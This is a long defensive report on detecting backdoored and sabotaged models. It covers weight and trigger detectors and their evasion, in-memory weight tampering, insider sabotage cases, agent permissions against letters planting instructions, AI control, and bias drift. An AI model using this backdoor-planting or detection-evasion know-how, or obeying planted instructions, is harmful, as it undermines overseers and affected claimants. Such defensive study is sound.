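Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast, took little compute, and worked best on smaller models when the tester also had similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Lazarus edits are an exception, because they change a few neurons a lot. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to find out how edited models can be recognised, then built a detector from what they found. The detector measures the size of three sets of weights for each neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer, where the edits are, and checks whether they are unusually large or small compared with those of neighbouring neurons. It works without a clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of edited test models and 9.7% of clean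 ones.

The researchers also gave 114 edited models and 103 clean ones to two advanced AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each system had up to two hours to inspect a model's weights and run it, with no hint about the trigger or where the edit might be.

A detector's result should change a buyer's estimate of the odds that a model has been edited. If the detector flags the model, the buyer should multiply those odds by the share of edited models it flags divided by the share of clean models it flags. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the odds fall, and the buyer should multiply them by the share of edited models it misses divided by the share of clean models it passes.

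| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | An alarm multiplies the odds by | No alarm multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-pattern detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 9 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 75 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 29 | 0.45 |

The weight-pattern detector is the most reassuring when it finds nothing, but its alarms are weak evidence. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had such an edit, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 97 false alarms and probably one true one. An alarm from Astra is much stronger evidence, although the figure of 75 is based on a single false alarm and the true value could easily be half or double that. Astra either called a model edited or gave no verdict, whereas Opus 5.5 wrongly cleared 47 of the 114 edited models. A buyer could run the weight-pattern detector on every model and send the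 ones it flags to Astra.

These rates cover only one kind of backdoor in variants of three models, and they may be much worse for other backdoors or models. The researchers can guarantee detection only under certain conditions, including that the edit uses one neuron for each piece of the planted output, so the guarantee would not cover an edit built differently.

Testers can also study *activations*, the signals that pass through a neural network as it processes an input. Spectral Signatures, the filter described earlier, uses them. The filter can miss triggers designed to evade it, and it can also raise false suspicions. In one test by Pleiter and colleagues on forest data, a class that was not the attacker's target produced a pattern that a defender could have mistaken for poisoning.

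A simpler idea is to look for neurons that ordinary inputs never activate, since a backdoor might depend on them. Pleiter and colleagues removed neurons from a poisoned network, starting with the least active. The backdoor's success rate began to fall only after they had removed about 20% of the neurons, and they had to remove half to eliminate the backdoor. The network had apparently learned to recognise the trigger with neurons that it also used for ordinary records. Lazarus leaves a clearer trace because someone edits particular neurons by hand, whereas training can spread a backdoor across many.

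### Comparing with the declared base model

Many models on offer are altered versions of a published base model. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, the buyer can compare the model's hash with the original's, which will differ if even one weight has changed. This is by far the most reliable test in this section, but it works only if the buyer gets the original hash from a source the attacker does not control.

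Most suppliers fine-tune the model for a task or compress it to run on cheaper machines, so its hashes differ from the original's even when no one has tampered with it. The buyer then has to subtract the original weights from the supplier's and look at where they changed. According to Microsoft's advice, reported by Help Net Security, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few sets of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told the site that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

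One detector catches 91.4% of edits without a reference, but it also raises a false alarm on nearly one clean model in ten. It is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than which to reject.

Comparing the model with its base can also miss a backdoor. If an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, the backdoor is added along with the legitimate changes and is probably spread just as widely. An attacker who knows about the comparison could also fine-tune the model after editing it, to hide the edit among other changes. If someone corrupted the base, the backdoor is in both copies and doesn't show up in the difference between them.

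### Tree-based scoring models

Most of these methods were designed for neural networks. Boosted trees have no neurons, attention or activations. Small changes to an input also usually leave a tree's score unchanged, so the step-by-step search used in trigger inversion has no gradient to follow. Pleiter and colleagues tested their defences only on neural networks.

However, trees train quickly, score records very fast and use rules that anyone can read. The three checks below make use of these properties, although nobody seems to have published detection rates for them.

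The simplest test is to train the model again. A data scientist who did not train the original repeats the training with the stored data and code and the same random seed (the number that determines all the program's random choices). On the same software and hardware, this should normally produce an identical model. A difference means that the software is not fully repeatable or that somebody altered the finished model. If the agency picks the seed, the contractor can't tamper with the random numbers. The test does not detect poisoned data, because both models learn from it.

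If the backdoor was planted through poisoned data, the agency can search for the trigger. It takes 100 confirmed frauds that the model scored as high-risk, writes the same combination of values into all of them, and checks whether their scores fall sharply. With 40 columns, there are 9,880 ways to choose three columns. If the model distinguishes about 20 values in each column, each choice has 8,000 combinations, for a total of 79 million. Testing them all on 100 claims requires 7.9 billion scores, which takes about 22 hours on one server at 100,000 scores a second. A column with 500 bank branches would add nearly two days.

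That is practical once a quarter, but searching for four-column triggers would take the same server almost six months. An attacker who knew about the search would use a longer trigger, or the method of Tajalli and colleagues, which makes small changes to every column. The search is most useful against the odd, memorable combinations that a fraud ring could put on a form.

Some combinations lower the score for good reason. For example, a claimant who has received the same pension for 20 years is probably a low risk. A search also can't distinguish planted triggers from the "natural Trojans" that Reese and colleagues describe. To check a combination, the agency can try it on a *frozen reference model*, an earlier trusted version that it keeps unchanged. If the combination lowers the score only in the new model, staff should look up the training claims that contain it. If the same investigator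 marked forty of those claims "honest" and all forty came from one broker, staff would need to find out why.

Testers can also read the model's trees. XGBoost can list, for each final group of records, roughly how much training data reached it and how far it moves the score. A tester can sort this list to find groups that contain little data but move the score far towards "honest". Boosting works in many small steps, so a backdoor may be split across dozens of trees and look minor in each. For that reason, reading the trees can't replace the search.

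### Model files, signatures and inventories

The malicious code mentioned earlier needs a file format that allows code to run. Python's pickle is one such format, and data scientists often use it to save tree models. Other formats hold only numbers and a description of the model's structure. XGBoost can save its trees as plain text, and many language models come in the safetensors format. An agency can remove most of this risk by accepting only such formats, and it can scan any supporting code that comes with the model, but neither precaution reveals a learned backdoor.

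*Model signing* applies digital signatures to finished model files, so that the customer's software can refuse to load an altered one. iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian technology news report, says that Microsoft is working on such signatures and on automatic analysis of weights for Foundry, its AI model platform. Microsoft also plans to check where models came from and admit only trusted publishers.

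Signing a model's weights, like signing data, stops someone who swaps the file on its way to the customer, but not an insider who edits the weights before the developer signs them, which is the threat that worries Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask for the declared base model, a list of modifications and evidence of audits, and warn that a model's popularity is not evidence that it is safe.

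A *component inventory* lists a system's base model, datasets, fine-tuning steps and software libraries in a standard form, preferably with a hash for each. Its main benefit is that if someone discovers that a public model was corrupted, an agency can find out in minutes which of its systems contain that model, instead of having to ask every supplier. Its accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge of its own sources.

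### An acceptance procedure

The hypothetical agency must decide whether to accept two models: the scoring model, which it retrains every quarter, and the supplier's language model, which changes whenever the supplier releases a new version. Someone who did not build the model being tested should run the procedure and have the authority to reject that model.

1. Compute the file's hash, check the signature and compare the inventory with the contract. If anything doesn't match, stop until the supplier or the data scientists explain it.
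2. Scan the file and its supporting code on a machine with no network connection, before anyone loads the model. Refuse formats that can run code.
3. Rebuild the scoring model from the stored data, code and seed. Compare the language model's weights with its declared base. If the supplier won't hand over the weights, ask who has made that comparison and what they found.
4. Search for triggers. On the scoring model, run the three-column search and read the most suspicious groups in the trees. On the language model, run a weight-pattern detector and a trigger-inversion scanner if the files are available, and try plausible dates, names and phrases in any case.
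5. Run the same tests on copies in which colleagues have secretly planted backdoors. If the tests miss those, they say little about the real model.
6. Investigate every alarm. If nobody can explain it, reject the model. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor without harm to the model as an unsolved problem, so a repaired model is a poor substitute for a clean one.
7. Sign the accepted file and store the test results with its hash, so that the running service can refuse any other file.

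The fifth step accounts for most of the work the first time. The data scientists already have a use for such copies, which the experiment suggested earlier, with 250 artificial records, produces. For the quarterly scoring model, the whole procedure might take a week or two, much of it spent waiting for the computer. A small agency could leave out the trigger-inversion scanner, which needs specialists, but the hash, the rebuild and the file scan need few resources.

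### What a pass means

Passing a test lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor by an amount that depends on the test. Suppose the agency thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a downloaded language model has a Lazarus edit. If the weight-pattern detector finds nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. If Opus 5.5 is the only auditor and raises no alarm, it falls to about one in 2,200. If the agency strongly distrusts the model's source and starts with a chance of one in ten, the same two results lower it to about 1% and 5%, respectively.

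Passing a test doesn't change the probability that the model has a backdoor the test cannot detect. The agency also can't multiply the reductions in probability from several tests, because a backdoor that escapes one detector may well escape the others for the same reason.

The planted copies limit what the agency can claim about its tests. If colleagues plant 20 backdoors and the testers find all 20, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%, since a test with that rate would find all 20 about one time in 20. This estimate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones.

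After a clean result, the agency could truthfully write: "This file is the one the supplier signed. It contains no code that runs on loading. We rebuilt it from our records and got the same model. We searched for triggers of up to three fields and found none, using a search that found all 20 backdoors we planted." These results don't prove that the model has no backdoor. They apply only to the exact file tested, identified by its hash, so the agency has to repeat the tests after the next retraining, even if the code hasn't changed.

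## Preventing sabotage of a running system

An acceptance test covers a model as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, someone with the right access can delete or edit the records the model scores, move the threshold for who gets checked, reword a language model's instructions, or alter the weights once a server has loaded them. Some of these changes stop the service and bring complaints within hours, while others leave it running with slightly wrong results, possibly for years.

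### Databases deleted during a dismissal

Opexus, a Washington company, supplies more than 45 US federal agencies with software for public-records requests and investigation files. On 18 February 2025 it dismissed two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in a video meeting. It had just learned that Sohaib had a criminal record. Both brothers had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to hacking offences.

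The company cut off Sohaib's access during the meeting but left Muneeb's open, and Muneeb used it for the next 56 minutes, according to Information Age's *Double trouble*. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* says that the brothers deleted about 96 government databases over several hours. An earlier investigation by the security firm Mandiant counted just over 30 deleted databases and found that Muneeb's account copied 1,805 files to a USB drive more than an hour after the dismissal, according to a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal ran as *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

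A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegal possession of a firearm. The indictment alleges that Muneeb deleted the databases. It also alleges that, about a minute after deleting one of them, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Both brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025.

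The damage was obvious because two of the company's main products stopped working and customers asked why. Recovery was harder. Several agencies said they had lost every records request filed in a four-day window starting on 14 February, possibly because the company restored a four-day-old backup. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected requests filed up to 18 March. Almost a year after the deletions, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases, and why it had not ended both men's access at once.

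Opexus also told customers it had no evidence that the brothers took sensitive customer information. Analysts at one affected agency pointed out that Mandiant's findings contradicted this. A customer that relies on its supplier's account of an incident can therefore be misled about what it has lost, so it should keep its own copy of the access logs.

### Investment models at Two Sigma

The American hedge fund Two Sigma uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that Jian Wu, a model developer at the firm, manipulated some of these models to increase his own pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Prosecutors have also indicted him for fraud, alleging that he gained $23.5 million and caused $165 million of harm to clients (Stempel, Reuters, 2025). Two Sigma dismissed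 Wu in 2024, after he had worked there for six years. Prosecutors describe him as a fugitive, and no court has tested the charges.

The regulator's complaint against the firm itself is more useful to anyone designing controls because, if its allegations are true, the firm had the information it needed to prevent the loss. The regulator alleged that employees had noticed vulnerabilities in the models and that Two Sigma took four years to address them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). It also accused the firm of breaking a whistleblower protection rule. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and repaid the $165 million to clients, without admitting or denying the allegations.

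The alleged motive is also worth adding to a threat map. Wu needed no outside buyer or accomplice, because his employer was paying him.

### Fast16 and calculations made wrong on purpose

Fast16 is malware that alters engineering simulations. Its oldest parts date from about 2005, but the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis only in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Fast16* reports that SentinelOne could not identify every program the malware targeted, but suggested candidates that included tools for structural design and for modelling coastal water. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

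The software installs a driver, a component that runs deep inside Windows, which changes parts of the simulation program as the computer reads it from disk. The program then works normally in almost every case, including car-crash simulations. One of the three tampering routines acts only when the user is simulating a high explosive and the material being compressed passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which Symantec says uranium can reach only inside an imploding weapon. The routine then lowers the calculated pressure further as density rises, at a rate that would bring it to 1% of the true value at 60 grams per cubic centimetre.

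Fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network. According to SecurityWeek, this kept users from discovering the sabotage by repeating a calculation on another machine. Checking a hash of the stored program would not have revealed the sabotage either, because Fast16 changed the program as it was loaded into memory.

Nobody has established how fast16 affected its victims' work. Symantec notes that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, since fast16 changed only some of the output values. It also found that the attackers seem to have added rules for an old version of a program after adding rules for a newer one, possibly because users had gone back to the old version when their results looked odd. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with users distrusting their software without knowing why.

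Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring to reveal most sabotage of models. It would probably have missed fast16, though, because ordinary simulations still gave correct results.

| | Opexus | Two Sigma (alleged) | Fast16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access held | Administrator account left open during dismissal | Model developer's normal access | A driver on the victims' computers |
| Damage | About 96 databases deleted | $165 million of harm to clients | Wrong results in simulated detonations; real effect unknown |
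| How it came to light | Products stopped working | Staff had noticed the weakness years earlier | Security researchers, about 20 years later |
| Recovery | Weeks for some agencies; some data permanently lost | Four years to address the weakness; clients repaid | Unknown |

### Changing weights in memory

A server must load a language model's weights from a stored file into memory before the model can answer anything. In 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change the weights in memory. According to CNN's report, published by Scripps News, in one case a model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than it had before, and in another a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

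For the attack to work, the attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either a data processing unit (a chip that helps to run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely). Some security settings must also be switched off. The attacker can then read and modify the server's memory through the data processing unit.

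Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but says other makers' hardware could be open to the same attack. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing new to the industry in these "hypothetical scenarios" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside specialists consulted by CNN found the work credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, described it as fundamentally the same as earlier attacks that write directly to memory. Their comments are compatible with Nvidia's reply, since the method is old and the defence exists, but an organisation has to check that its data centre has switched the defence on. In the summer of 2026, another researcher, HD Moore, disclosed several vulnerabilities in management controllers that could give an attacker the necessary foothold.

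Dominic Rizzo, the other specialist CNN consulted, called the method "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure". If he is right, scoring models are probably exposed as well, since their thresholds are also numbers held in memory. Signing the model file does not help, because the attack leaves the file unchanged. Restarting the service from the signed file would remove the altered weights, but an attacker who still had access could put them back within a minute.

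The organisation can put the management controllers on a separate network, install their security updates and turn on the memory protections. It can also send the model fixed test questions every hour and compare the answers with stored ones. This would reveal crude damage but miss a change that affects only answers about Taiwan, unless a test question was about Taiwan.

### Approving changes to models and settings

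Most saboteurs won't need to tamper with memory if they can edit a setting. Suppose a manager at the invented agency adds a rule that exempts one office, which handles 5% of claims, from checks. About 100 of its claims would normally be among the 2,000 that go to investigators each month. The software now skips them and sends the next 100 claims in the ranking instead. Investigators still receive 2,000 cases and the scores are still correct, but about 64 frauds that they would have caught go through.

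To prevent this, the agency can require two people to approve any change to the model, the threshold, the exemption rules or the language model's standing instructions. The instructions are easy to overlook because they are only a few paragraphs long, but one added sentence telling the language model to treat missing receipts as unimportant could affect all 2,000 summaries.

Requiring a second person to approve each change does little good if that person approves everything. The software should therefore apply each proposed change to last month's claims and show the approver which claims would enter or leave the referral list, broken down by office. In the example, the approver would see 100 claims disappear from a single office. If the agency makes 20 changes a month and each review takes half an hour, the rule takes ten hours of staff time a month. The rule does not protect against two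 people who agree to cheat.

Urgent repairs need an exception to the requirement for a second person's approval. A sensible rule would let one person restore the last accepted version at any time, since the worst result is a slightly outdated model. Any other emergency change could expire after 24 hours unless a second person approves it.

*Separated duties* means dividing the work so that no one person can both make a harmful change and hide it. The data scientist who trains a model should not install it, and neither the trainer nor the installer should be able to edit the logs or delete the backups. Large organisations can do this easily. The invented agency has only three data scientists, so when one is on holiday and another is ill, the third has to do everything or wait. The agency could train someone in the finance or audit department to install models from a checklist. The training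 would take a few days and give the agency an approver who doesn't report to the data scientists' manager.

### Software agents that can change data

A software agent is a language model that can act as well as write text, for example by running commands or editing a database. CNN's report on Eclypsium mentions multiple cases of AI agents attacking governments and companies, so an organisation shouldn't assume that an agent will follow its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means detecting and blocking a model's harmful actions while it runs, because nobody may ever be certain that the model is sound.

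Permissions are the simplest form of such control, because they work regardless of why the agent behaves as it does. Suppose the hypothetical agency uses an agent to correct misspelt addresses and merge duplicate claims. The agent should have its own account, so that the logs distinguish its edits from those of the employee who started it. It needs permission to read claims and propose changes to a few named fields, but not to delete records, edit logs, access backups or grant permissions.

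The agency has to decide how many changes the agent can make without a person's approval. If the agent proposes 1,000 corrections a day and a clerk takes 20 seconds to check each, the clerk spends about five and a half hours a day checking, which may cancel much of the saving. The agency could instead let the agent make up to 1,000 changes a day and have the clerk review a sample the next morning. In the worst case, a faulty agent would damage 1,000 claims, or 1% of a month's total, before anyone noticed, and the clerk could reverse the damage if the database had kept the old values.

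An agent that reads claimants' documents should not also have permission to change their records, because a claimant could plant instructions in a letter. The agency can split the work between two programs. One reads the letter and fills in a short form with fixed fields, and the other changes records based only on that form. This prevents many attacks, though a claimant could still get a false value into one of the fields.

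Agents also complicate two-person approval. If a data scientist's coding agent writes a change and the data scientist approves it, only one person has been involved. An agent's work should count as the work of whoever runs it, and a second agent should not count as a second person.

### Cutting off access

An organisation that dismisses someone should close all of that person's accounts by the start of the dismissal meeting. At Opexus, one of two accounts stayed open. If the brothers deleted all 96 databases in the 56 minutes that Information Age describes, they deleted one every 35 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to notice and respond.

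Closing a dismissed employee's personal accounts may not be enough, because they still know any passwords they shared with other staff. The organisation has to change those passwords when it closes the accounts, along with any stored in scripts, which often belong to no one in particular. After his dismissal, Sohaib Akhter claimed in an email to dozens of government employees that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to reach the databases, though he had an obvious grudge and the claim may be false.

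To do this in time, the personnel department has to tell a system administrator about the dismissal in advance, which some managers will resist because the news can leak. The administrator also needs an up-to-date list of each person's accounts. Maintaining that list might take a few hours a month at an organisation the agency's size. A rehearsal on a volunteer's accounts would show whether the list is complete.

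The agency can also limit the harm that any open account can do. Many database systems can hold deleted data for a fixed period, such as 30 days, before erasing it. A mass deletion would then cause an outage of a few hours instead of a permanent loss, as long as the person deleting the data can't shorten the period. Keeping the data takes extra storage, and staff need a separate procedure for information that the law requires them to erase quickly.

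### Logs and backups

A saboteur who can edit the logs can hide what happened, which is why the alleged question to the AI tool matters. A *tamper-evident log* does not prevent edits but makes them visible. Each new entry includes a hash calculated from its own text and from the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H( text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1 )

H is the hash function. If an intruder rewrites entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value used in entry 501. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate every later hash, which would be possible if the whole log were on one machine. The agency therefore sends the latest hash to a system that its own administrators can't change, perhaps one belonging to an auditor. After that, nobody can alter an earlier entry without creating a mismatch with the stored hash.

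Entries made since the last transfer are still unprotected. With hourly transfers, an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of activity, which is longer than the 56 minutes at Opexus. Sending every entry to the outside system as it is written closes this gap. It also preserves the original text, whereas a hash shows only that someone changed it. The storage is cheap for a system that handles 100,000 claims a month. Reading the logs takes more effort, but if nobody reads them, they are useful only after the damage is done.

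Backups protect against deletion if they are recent and the saboteur can't delete them too. The invented agency receives about 3,300 claims a day, so restoring from a four-day-old backup would lose about 13,000 claims, while restoring from a nightly backup would lose at most one day's claims. The account that writes the backups should not be able to erase them, and the agency's ordinary administrators should have no access to that account.

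Slow tampering is a harder problem. If someone alters records for 90 days and the agency keeps backups for 30, every backup contains false records. The agency could also save a copy of the database at each quarterly retraining and keep it for several years. It could then compare an old copy with the current database and investigate any closed cases that had changed.

An organisation has to restore a backup to know whether it works. Once a quarter, staff could load a backup on an isolated machine, count the records, compare their hashes with those in the log and score a day's claims. This might take two people a day. They should record how long the restoration took, because managers tend to underestimate it.

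### Recalculating the results

Recalculating some of the system's answers elsewhere is the most direct way to check that they are right, which none of the measures so far does. The sampling formula used earlier for triggers applies here. If someone alters 1% of the outputs at random, a random sample of 300 will include at least one altered output with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

But a saboteur with something to gain has no reason to alter outputs at random. The figures in the table apply if the agency recalculates 300 of its 100,000 scores each month.

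| What the saboteur alters | Altered scores | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of claims at random | 1,000 | 95% |
| All of the fraud ring's claims | 50 | 14% |
| Only those the model would have flagged | 21 or 22 | 6% |
| One large claim | 1 | 0.3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ring's 50 claims, the agency would need to recalculate nearly 6,000. If the ring had only one claim, the agency would need to recalculate 95,000. A saboteur who learns in advance which claims are in the sample can leave those alone, and the chance falls to zero. Random sampling would have failed against Fast16 in much the same way, because someone who repeated 300 car-crash simulations would have found nothing wrong, even on a clean computer.

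For a scoring model, the agency can recalculate every score rather than a sample, because one server can score a month's claims in about a second at the speed assumed for the trigger search. Comparing the two full lists of scores would reveal even a single altered score. The comparison should also include the referral list, to reveal the exempted office.

Making the second calculation independent takes the most work. The second machine should load the signed model file itself, run under a different administrator and have no network connection to the first. If an infection like fast16 can spread from one to the other, both will produce the same wrong answer. Someone also has to maintain the second machine and investigate mismatches, many of which will come from rounding or late records. Staff who see harmless mismatches every month may stop looking closely, so those causes should be removed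 early.

Recalculating every score on a second machine does not detect false inputs. If an insider changes the income on a claim, both machines use the changed figure and produce the same score. To detect the change, the agency has to check the record against the original form or confirm it with the claimant's employer. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours.

The agency can use those hours much better by choosing which claims to check. Suppose that staff edit the income or bank details on 500 claims a month after submission, and that the insider's 50 are among them. Checking 30 of those 500 at random gives about a 96% chance of including at least one false edit, compared with 14% for 300 checks spread over all claims. The agency needs a reliable change record to identify the 500 edited claims. It should also keep some checks completely random, because an insider who learns the selection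 rule will find a way to avoid it.

A person has to check a language model's summaries, because the same model may word its answer differently each time. If readers compare 300 of the 2,000 monthly summaries with the underlying files, they have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the ring's 21 or 22 flagged claims, but they still have to notice that its summary is slanted. At 20 minutes a file, the comparison takes 100 hours a month, so a small agency might do it only for the largest claims.

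This kind of checking also catches accidental errors. In spring 2026, according to CNN, a US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, and it wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear components. The resulting report almost led the US military to board the ship. CNN does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. A colleague who compared its answer with the original intelligence would probably have found the mistake.

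## Measuring bias and tracking how it changes

An organisation notices bias drift only if it splits its results by group and compares them over time. Recalculating every score on a second machine won't reveal the drift, because both machines run the same model on the same records and produce the same scores.

### Why bias changes without an attacker

The people being scored may change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations between 2001 and 2011, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. These figures cover all patients, so they are not evidence of bias drift. But if treatment had improved faster for one group than another, the model would have overestimated that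 group's risk by more.

The meaning of an outcome can also change. Suppose the invented agency starts counting late reports of part-time earnings as fraud. If part-time work is more common in group B, the next model will probably flag that group more often, even though its members' behavior hasn't changed.

Some systems calculate a value once and use it for years, so a property valuation can stay in force while the market changes. Retraining can shift errors from one group to another even when it improves average performance. An organisation's decisions also determine which outcomes it later observes, so decisions made using one model become part of the next model's training data.

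### Feedback loops

Predictive policing is the standard example of decisions that shape later data. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crimes would happen, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. According to the news site The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. An American Mathematical Society essay quotes Lum and Isaac's finding that some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

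Officers sent to those neighbourhoods would make more arrests there, and the new arrests would seem to confirm the prediction. PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The company's founders later reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or police analysts chose the locations. That is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have had the same bias. Lum and Isaac used a simulation, which shows how a feedback loop could arise but does not establish that one did.

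Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for one district and blue for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing about the other district that day.

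If the two districts have equal crime rates, their shares settle at levels that depend on the starting balls and early luck, with no tendency to return to half. If one rate is even slightly higher, that district's share slowly rises towards 100%. Suppose patrols discover an incident on 12% of visits to the red district and 10% of visits to the blue one, and the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. By the time it holds 10,000 red balls, it will hold about 4,600 blue ones on average. The police will then spend 68% of their days in a district with 55% of the crime.

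Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to count a discovery less often if the police were more likely to be there. If the police have a 68% chance of patrolling the red district, a discovery there adds a ball only 32% of the time. The discarded discoveries offset the extra visits, so new balls accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. They also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

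The invented agency also has a feedback loop. In the month described earlier, 3% of claims in each group were fraudulent, and investigators confirmed 840 frauds among group A's 70,000 claims and 450 among group B's 30,000. Because the agency labels all other claims "honest", the training data show a fraud rate of 1.2% for group A and 1.5% for group B. Group B therefore looks 25% riskier only because investigators checked it more. If the next model catches 36% of group A's frauds and 60% of group B's, the false difference grows, with recorded rates of 1.08% for group A and 1.8% for group B.

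To break the loop, the agency could investigate 300 of the 98,000 unflagged claims at random each month and count each one about 327 times in training, so that they represent all the unflagged claims. This weighting follows the same logic as the urn correction. The results would be noisy because the sample would contain only about five frauds, each with a large influence on the model.

### Cook County's property assessments

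*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. An assessor estimates what each home is worth, and the owner's tax bill depends on that estimate. The tax counts as fair here if every home is assessed at the same fraction of its market price. Assessors tend to value cheap homes at a higher fraction, so the owners of those homes pay a higher rate. Economists call this regressive.

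The study's main measure is the *price slope*:

price slope = change in ln(assessed value ÷ sale price) for each increase of 1 in ln(sale price)

A slope of zero means the assessor treats cheap and expensive homes equally, and a negative slope means the assessor overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. If the slope is −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another has an assessment ratio about 27% lower. Liu compared homes within the same township and quarter, which removes the effect of general rises and falls in local assessments.

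Until 2018 the county used simple regressions for each township, followed by undocumented manual adjustments. A new assessor then introduced gradient-boosted trees and richer location data. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. This staggered rollout let Liu compare the change in each region's slope with the change over the same months in regions the county was not revaluing.

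| | Chicago, 2021 | North, 2022 | South, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price slope before | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated effect of the revaluation on the slope (standard error) | +0.216 (0.037) | +0.042 (0.029) | +0.007 (0.033) |
| Average assessment error at the previous and new revaluations | 40.0% and 28.0% | 17.1% and 15.9% | 26.7% and 26.7% |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the regressivity, and the improvement lasted through the two years studied. Liu gives the example of two homes, one worth $200,000 and the other $543,000. The cheaper home's assessment fell by 19.4%, or about $39,000, relative to the other's. If the whole adjustment were made to the cheaper home, its annual tax would fall by about $660. Appeals did not undo the improvement, although owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won more.

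Assessments in the northern suburbs were already accurate, so the new system had little to correct. In the southern suburbs, assessments in 2017 were as regressive as Chicago's. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The assessed values from 2017 stayed in force until 2020, so the ratio of assessment to price fell fastest for the cheap homes. Over those three years, the price slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38, which means the assessments became less regressive even though no one had changed them.

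The boom then stalled in 2023, just as the new model came into use. The model had valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so it overvalued the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest, many of which were cheap. In Chicago, where such neighbourhoods kept rising after the 2021 revaluation, the same kind of model undervalued them. An evaluator might have concluded from Chicago alone that the algorithm makes taxes fairer, or from the South alone that it has no effect.

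### How certain the Cook County results are

The standard errors in the table are calculated as if the county's 38 townships were independent. But the county introduced the system by region, so there are only three units to compare. With a method designed for few units, the probability of a result as large as Chicago's arising by chance is 3% when the analysis includes neighbourhood racial composition and 8% when it does not. For the difference of 0.238 between Chicago and the South, the probability is 11%. Another test repeats the analysis as if each region in turn had been the one treated, and it cannot give a probability below one in three because there are only three regions. The Chicago finding is fairly persuasive because of its size and abrupt timing, but less so on the formal tests.

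The South's drift is less certain still. The slope was −0.463 with a standard error of 0.056 in 2017, and −0.379 with a standard error of 0.063 in 2020. Liu gives no standard error for the change. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 0.084, as large as the change. It is probably smaller, because both estimates come from the same townships, but a reader cannot tell by how much. The slope that compares only neighbourhood averages moved further, from −0.23 to −0.05, which is about twice the standard error of that change if its two estimates are also treated as independent. Faster price growth in cheap neighbourhoods should affect this slope in particular, so that explanation is plausible even though the change in the overall slope is imprecise. Some of the movement may also come from a change in which homes people sold.

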